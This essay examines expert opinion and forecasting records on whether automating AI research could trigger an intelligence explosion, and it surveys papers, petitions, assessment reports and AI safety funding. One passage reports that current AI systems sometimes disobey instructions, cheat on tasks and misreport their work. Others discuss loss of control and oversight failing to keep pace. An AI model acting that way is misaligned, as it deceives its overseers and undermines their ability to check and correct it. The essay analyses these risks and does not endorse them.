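*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026, is about the intelligence explosion itself and has unusually prominent authors. They include the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Horvitz. Another is Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, who is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). All of them wrote in a personal capacity. Alongside these leaders of the wider field, the author list includes a specialist in the subject, Tom Davidson of Forethought.

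Their central claim is that "preliminary evidence suggests that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible". They also expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and they want governments to treat preparation as urgent.

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023 the best AI systems could complete research tasks that took an expert seconds, and now they can complete tasks that take an expert hours to days. One automated system produced ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where review can be less strict than at the main conference.

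Chan and colleagues then estimate how many researchers a company could add by running copies of an expert-level system. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. Thousands of people do this work at the leading companies today. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

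Whether such a workforce would produce accelerating progress depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues cite new estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They model the growth of software quality, *A*, as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *c* sets the starting speed, *λ* measures how much more a larger workforce achieves, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *r* is *λ*/*β*. Across the three areas, *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* averages 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

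The value of *λ*, 1.40, looks too high. At that value, twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. The result doesn't depend much on *λ*, though. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The uncertainty about *r* matters far more. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last is entirely above 1, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that fades even after full automation. Chan and colleagues also concede that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's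 main training, could make it higher.

They are similarly open about the other obstacles.

| Obstacle | How it could slow the loop | How Chan and colleagues rate the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each advance takes more work than the last | Would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Computing power | Bigger models may need bigger experiments | Mixed; if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, the software loop fails |
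| Data | Internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028 | Varies by field; AI research can test its own changes quickly, while biology often can't |
| Hard-to-automate tasks | People remain the slowest part of the process | Indirect; nobody knows which tasks will resist automation |
| Slow processes | A training run can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

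They add that AI does not yet raise productivity enough to start an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching that point. Current systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. Even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The case for preparing rests on what an intelligence explosion could do. Dangers could arrive faster than defences, since a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Researchers could lose the opportunity and the skill to check what AI systems were building. A state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Because laws and institutions take years to build, Chan and colleagues want governments to start before they know whether they will need them. They propose that companies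 report how far they have automated their research, that governments develop ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and that countries practise their response in war games. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's research organisation, GovAI, also suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow.

The paper gives no probability or date for an intelligence explosion. The closest it comes to a date is a tentative extrapolation that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where the paper uses "could", but also reported the authors' doubts. The paper describes it as "tricky" to define precisely what would count as an explosion. Members of the AAAI panel had wanted a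 precise definition seventeen years earlier.

At least one author, Clark, goes further when he writes alone. His *Automating AI Research* puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at above 60%. This forecast covers only automation, the first half of the argument, and Clark calls what would follow nearly impossible to forecast. A text with 22 authors has to be worded so that the most cautious of them will accept it, so "could" may understate what several of them believe.

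### Who disagreed or stayed out

The best-known absentee is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports that he had no part in the paper. Three days after it came out, Fortune published an interview headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

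The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's technical objection that today's language models lack real intelligence, which he sees as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. If he is right, language models might automate the routine parts of AI research and still fail to produce the new ideas that a runaway loop needs. That is a reason to think an explosion from current methods is unlikely, but it doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. LeCun is developing a different kind of AI at a new company, AMI Labs.

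Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, objects mainly to the attention superintelligence gets. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération, he called it "a science-fiction term" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it does great harm when it dominates public debate. Asked whether young researchers share the fear of extinction, he said he saw it among young people at AI companies, not among researchers. The surveys don't support him on that point, since most of the published researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

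A few days before the paper appeared, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no measurement produces Hinton's figure. Hinton's reply supports only the claim that the risk should be a priority, and it assumes the 10% that Huang disputes.

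The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, one of them will eventually surpass people. This answers Pinker's point about a single quantity better than his point about experiment. A very intelligent system may still have to wait for a drug trial, one of the limits Chan and colleagues concede.

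Absence from a paper's author list does not always mean disagreement. None of the paper's 22 authors lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind. Yet The Decoder reports that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told Google's 2026 developer conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and he thinks AGI is possible within five years. An author list also does not show whom the organisers asked, who refused, or who never answered.

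### What signatures measure

The largest recent statement by scientists calls for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported on 13 October 2026 that around 400 scientists backed the call, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the number as 463, from 34 countries. Until better methods exist, the scientists want companies to keep such systems physically or logically cut off from outside networks.

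How common is a view that attracts about 400 signatures? The number of signatures is the product of four quantities:

signatures = *N* × *p* × *a* × *s*

where *N* is the size of the field, *p* the share who hold the view, *a* the share of those people whom the organisers reach, and *s* the share of those reached who sign. Take a field of 20,000, about the size of AI Impacts' invitation list. The other numbers are invented.

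| | Rare view, well-run campaign | Common view, weak campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the view | 5%, or 1,000 | 50%, or 10,000 |
| Organisers reach | 80% of them, or 800 | 20% of them, or 2,000 |
| Sign | 50% of those, or 400 | 20% of those, or 400 |

If 400 people sign a statement in a field of 20,000 researchers, at least 2% of the field shares the view, but only if every signatory belongs to the field and agrees with the text. The true share could be 5% or 50%. Knowing how many people refused to sign would narrow the range, but organisers rarely publish that number.

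Counting the signatories of the October letter hides their partial agreement with LeCun, who did not sign it. CNA reports that he regards the recent security incidents as mainly engineering failures. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories' description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun and the signatories differ on what should follow from these failures.

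Signatures are better evidence against a sweeping denial. If a critic says that no serious AI researcher believes an intelligence explosion is possible, the September paper refutes the claim, and a single name such as Barto's would have been enough. We can learn more from a list that the organisers did not choose. The Turing Awards for 2018 and 2024 went to five people for their work on neural networks and on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Three of the five, all but LeCun and Richard Sutton, co-wrote the paper. Five people are too few to represent a field, but this count at least gives a share of a defined group.

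The statements are also not independent pieces of evidence, because some of the same people are behind them. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, the call for red lines, the superintelligence statement and the October letter, and they co-wrote the September paper. Their names at the top of all five texts mostly show that the two men have held their position for years.

### Bodies that have to agree on a text

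Unlike the signatories of a petition, the members of an assessment body are chosen with help from governments or an international organisation and have to write a single account of the evidence. Members who disagree lose their say in the text if they refuse to sign it, so the writers have to find wording that both sides accept or report the disagreement.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, McDermid and colleagues (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, drew on 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with 96 experts. Unlike a petition, it recorded disagreement about loss of control: some experts thought it implausible, some thought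 it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the stakes were so high.

The latest full edition, from February 2026, handles self-improvement in the same way. Its writers considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Contributors included Hinton and Russell but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The assessment therefore included at least one sceptic whom the survey had missed. Wording acceptable to all these people is cautious, so it is significant that the report still included dramatic acceleration as a plausible outcome.

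The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists further findings, including that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that AI agents will soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. None of these findings is a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

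These bodies are not fully independent of the petitions. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and six of the September paper's 22 authors contributed to the 2026 edition of the report. A chair can influence which questions the members take up, though he can't dictate what they accept.

### A disagreement that experts mapped but could not settle

Toner and colleagues held a workshop at Georgetown University in July 2025 with the narrower aim of finding out why experts disagree about automated AI research. The participants came from leading AI companies, universities, government and civil society. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is also a co-author of the workshop report. Two of the report's diagrams adapt the work of Sayash Kapoor, who compares the *AI 2027* scenario with a view of AI as normal technology.

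Participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Each side could explain away the other's evidence, so even models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard did not resolve the disagreement. Toner and colleagues conclude that there is "no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau".

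They found that participants also disagreed about what would happen after AI had automated its own research. Some thought it obvious that such a system would be good at nearly everything else. Others expected it to need costly data and slow trial and error in each new field, which would delay its effects on the rest of the world and give governments time to respond. Someone in the second group could accept an explosion in AI research and still reject the singularity writers' picture of what follows.

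Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation. The September paper's most striking figure, AI's 80% share of code at Anthropic, is limited as evidence because it concerns engineering, where both groups already expected automation. Chan and colleagues also cite early results at higher levels, which are more likely to change a sceptic's mind. These include systems that in some situations predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed.

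### Which claims have eminent support

The texts can be compared on the four claims that debates about the singularity tend to run together.

| Text | An explosion is possible | It is more likely than not | It will come by a stated year | It deserves priority now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Left open | Sceptical | No date | Some related research |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, for extinction risk from AI in general |
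| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, for a ban on superintelligence |
| Georgetown workshop, 2025 | Broad agreement | No consensus | No date | Broad agreement |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Dramatic acceleration is plausible | No verdict | Plausible by 2030, among other outcomes | Leaves policy to governments |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No probability | No date | Yes, urgently |

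The possibility claim and the priority claim have both gained support from eminent people since 2009. Support for possibility is broader in one respect, because it includes an assessment that sceptics helped to write. Support for priority comes mainly from people who chose to sign joint statements, and Jordan and LeCun openly reject the priority claim.

The AAAI panel's scepticism, now seventeen years old, is the only collective judgement in the table on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Later groups either failed to agree or did not give a probability. No group of comparable standing appears to have endorsed a year for the explosion either, so Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 and Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of 2027 remain the views of one individual and one small team.

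## How majority and minority forecasts have turned out

Few people support Kurzweil's date of 2045 or Kokotajlo and colleagues' date of 2027, but past forecasts don't show that minority views about AI are usually wrong. For decades, people who predicted early dates were mostly wrong, even when they were in the majority. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

### Early dates that passed

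In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years late. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

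The men who predicted early dates led their field, so theirs was hardly a fringe view at the time. In Michie's 1973 poll, most computer scientists expected human-level machines by about 2022, but the minority who said it would take longer were right.

The singularity writers have missed dates too. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, but this is a mild error because he had called it only "more probable than not". Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not. Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions to grade as a group. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, had volunteers check about a hundred predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019, and they judged more than half false.

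Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also made the best-known study of past predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 forecasts made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year of the forecast. They reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed.

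Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts is not valid, because they misread a column of their spreadsheet as showing who was an expert when it recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. Katja Grace found the mistake in 2016, and they agreed that it was one. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, futurists and people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

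The tendency to predict AI in "about twenty years" still appears after the correction, but the sample has other limits. People who think human-level AI is centuries away seldom publish a date, so published dates are skewed early. In 2012, most of the predicted dates were still in the future, and few forecasts included a probability that could be scored. Someone who predicts every year that AI is twenty years away will also eventually be right without any special knowledge.

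### Recent forecasts that were too low

The first large test of recent forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions on topics ranging from pandemics to AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

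The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across the 38 questions, always predicting no change was more accurate than most individual forecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where things often stay as they are, and a habit of expecting little change may have made their AI forecasts worse.

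Todd found the same order over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated what happened the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Several of the forecasts come from LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The table also includes a spring 2026 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute.

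| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert); 50% (median member of the public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above most of the panel) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts); 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
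| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also assumed test scores would rise in a straight line. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of two points a year will be far too low once scores start climbing.

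His review is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The measures also tend to rise together, so the five misses are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. The cautious majority was right on one important point, that there would be no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's favorable view of company leaders' forecasts needs some qualification. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by early September 2026 and marked four as misses. Three of the misses were about 2025: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions,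 which are probably less accurate than average. Its results are still compatible with Todd's view, because his rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen, and a ledger that marks only hits and misses counts a one-year delay as a miss.

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 did better than the panels, at least on tests of AI skill. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited the 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI scored their forecasts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, compared with perhaps one in seven published researchers in 2023. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. They expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $16 billion,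 but it reached $30.4 billion.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 did not score better than other respondents on the five tests related to AI research. They averaged −0.014 and the rest averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39), but the early group should have scored higher if early dates for human-level AI reflected better knowledge of AI.

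Of the respondents, 90% expected HLMI by 2040, so this comparison included hardly any sceptics, and "long timelines" here mostly means the 2030s. But Epoch AI gives a better reason for the tie, which is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ largely on whether a high score is a sign that AI will soon do the corresponding job.

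### Scoring a forecast about a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven mathematical problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the time LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another, or to "substantially assist" in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

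On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that in September OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

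The Brier score is a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A quarter of the experts gave the event less than about a 30% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it more than about 81%. An expert at the lower boundary scores (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, and one at the upper boundary scores (0.81 − 1)², or 0.04. The table does the same for the earlier deadlines, counting the proof as a yes.

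| Deadline | Lower boundary | Score | Median | Score | Upper boundary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 0.94 | 10% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.64 |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 | 81% | 0.04 |

Most of the panel correctly thought the event more likely than not by 2040, but only about a quarter of the experts gave it even odds by 2030, so a minority was clearly closer on the earlier date. Published AI researchers were further off. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

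Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If someone believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when she reports what she believes. This holds only on average over many questions, and a single question can reward a poor forecaster. Whenever an event happens, someone who says 81% about everything will beat someone who always says 30%, but over a long series the first does better only if more than about 55% of the events happen.

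One proof should modestly shift a reader's trust toward the camp with the higher forecast. That camp gave the event an 81% chance, 2.7 times the other camp's 30%. A reader who had trusted both equally should now place about 73% of their trust in the higher camp on the subject of AI and mathematics.

Scoring long-range questions before their deadlines also favors forecasters who give high probabilities. A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2040 can resolve as yes at any time before then, but it can resolve as no only after 2040 ends. In 2026, the only such questions that can be scored are those where the event has already happened, and a forecaster who said 99% to all of them would score almost perfectly. Fair scoring has to wait until the deadlines pass or use questions with short deadlines.

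The yes is still formally provisional. Under LEAP's rules, the Clay Institute has to report that a solution exists, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided about the prize. The institute's rules also require two years to pass after publication. For that reason, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves as no because of the two-year rule, his score on it will be 0.0004 instead of 0.96. Some of the low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were therefore predictions about how long formal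 recognition would take.

The experts' written reasons are more revealing than their scores. Low forecasters argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques while a Millennium problem can take a whole career, and many thought that current kinds of AI could not produce new concepts. Alpöge's account is evidence against their view, since he says he chose the direction and Claude then made advances that left him behind. High forecasters relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The first solution came about twenty months later, from OpenAI. These forecasters were right to expect fast progress, but the evidence they relied on did not work out.

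### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* gives enough dated detail for readers to check its early stages. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts in his review. That estimate is not independent, because it comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

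The scenario came out in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 70% to 90% of that speed, the same events would come between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This calculation assumes that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario through its last year, and nothing so far supports that. The scenario's first two years extend trends that many people expected to continue, but its third year contains the intelligence explosion, which most researchers doubt and which has not yet been scored.

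Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, concludes nearly the opposite, that projections of imminent AGI have been far off. He doesn't score the forecasts, and he judges whether AGI has arrived and whether the forecasters understood politics, while Todd judges test results and revenue. A writer can correctly predict the next eighteen months of test scores and still be wrong about where they lead.

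### What would test an intelligence explosion

A fair test needs an outcome on which believers and doubters make different predictions. Rising scores don't qualify, because recursive self-improvement isn't the only explanation for rapid progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast, known as Bio Anchors, that estimated when the industry would have enough computing power for AGI and centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her method held up and that the date now looks about twenty years too late. People who had expected slow progress were wrong, but the improvement since 2020 came mainly from building giant data centres, and recursive self-improvement had barely begun to have effects.

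In a comment reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky calls the proof the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He expects the methods behind it to work on anything a computer can test, including improvements to AI itself. That is plausible for parts of AI research such as making a training program run faster, but a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could still choose poor experiments. Epoch AI also cautions that research tasks in tests are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real projects involve many people's work at once and millions of lines of code.

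In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions had almost no correlation with how much existential risk they expected by 2100. Their short-range records therefore don't help us decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have often been wrong even when forecasts of its abilities were roughly right. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation from a June 2026 interview. Regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and he had based his picture of the job on one former student who only read scans. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that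 people who predicted fast improvement have been right, but the growth and job losses that were supposed to follow have not yet appeared. An intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies and its effects spread slowly, so the missing growth and job losses are stronger evidence against the expected consequences than against the self-improvement loop.

The loop itself makes a measurable prediction, which depends on Forethought's *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Two successive doubling times, *d*₁ and *d*₂, therefore give an estimate:

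*r* = 1 / (1 + log₂(*d*₂/*d*₁))

Suppose three doublings take 8, 6 and 4.5 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the last, so *r* is about 1.7 and progress is accelerating. If they take 8, 9.6 and 11.5 months, *r* is about 0.8 and the feedback loop is weakening. The two camps expect different numbers, and neither could easily explain away a long series of them.

Nobody can run this test properly yet, because AI does not do all the research. While companies are still handing tasks over to AI, the doublings may get shorter only because AI's share of the work is growing, and that gain stops once AI does all of it. A useful record would need at least four figures at regular intervals: how much of the research AI does without people, how many people remain, how much computing power the experiments use, and how much software improves when the chips stay the same. A company could also set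 aside a fixed block of chips for research run entirely by AI and publish how long each doubling took.

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of sudden gains, and suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. They want companies to measure this in a standard way but expect them to hesitate, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less accurate than the companies' own measurements.

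Testing the wider claim, that technology as a whole would speed up tenfold, requires measurements outside AI, in fields where people have to wait for experiments. LEAP already includes one such question, about the share of sales of newly approved American drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2040, the median expert forecast 25% and the median superforecaster 45%, even though superforecasters had underestimated AI's test scores the most.

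## Influence on funding, the press and governments

People have acted on the forecast of an intelligence explosion for a quarter of a century, though nobody can yet test it. Donors have funded research into the danger, founders have started AI companies partly because of the forecast, and officials have mentioned self-improving AI in laws and security policy. These actions leave records, so influence should be easier to measure than belief, but good totals exist only for grants.

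| Measure of influence | Where the data are | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Funders' databases and announcements | Good recent totals, with gaps and overlaps |
| Organisations founded | Court testimony, interviews, founders' own writing | Case histories, but no full register |
| Press attention | Newspaper archives | Apparently no published count of articles on an intelligence explosion |
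| Mentions in legislatures | Hansard, the Congressional Record | Individual examples |
| Citations in policy documents | Overton, a database of government and think-tank papers | Individual examples |
| Public opinion | Polls | Several polls on extinction, few on self-improvement |

Whoever does the missing counts should compare them with total AI coverage. For example, if a newspaper published 1,000 articles on AI in 2022 and 10,000 in 2026, and the number mentioning superintelligence rose from 20 to 300, mentions would have risen fifteenfold. Their share of AI coverage would have risen only from 2% to 3%.

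### From one institute to a billion dollars a year

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that depended on private donors, including Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Larger sums arrived in 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which distributed it as grants for research on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, contributed to the same round of grants. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, lists Musk's gift alongside warnings from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

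Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

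Manifund, itself a small funder, compares the main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and warns that many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
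| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1,850 million |

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own announcement because Manifund combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Some money appears in two rows because one funder gave it to another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain because the foundation said in June that it was finalising grants but had not published a list of them by November. Even so, giving to AI safety has probably about tripled in a year.

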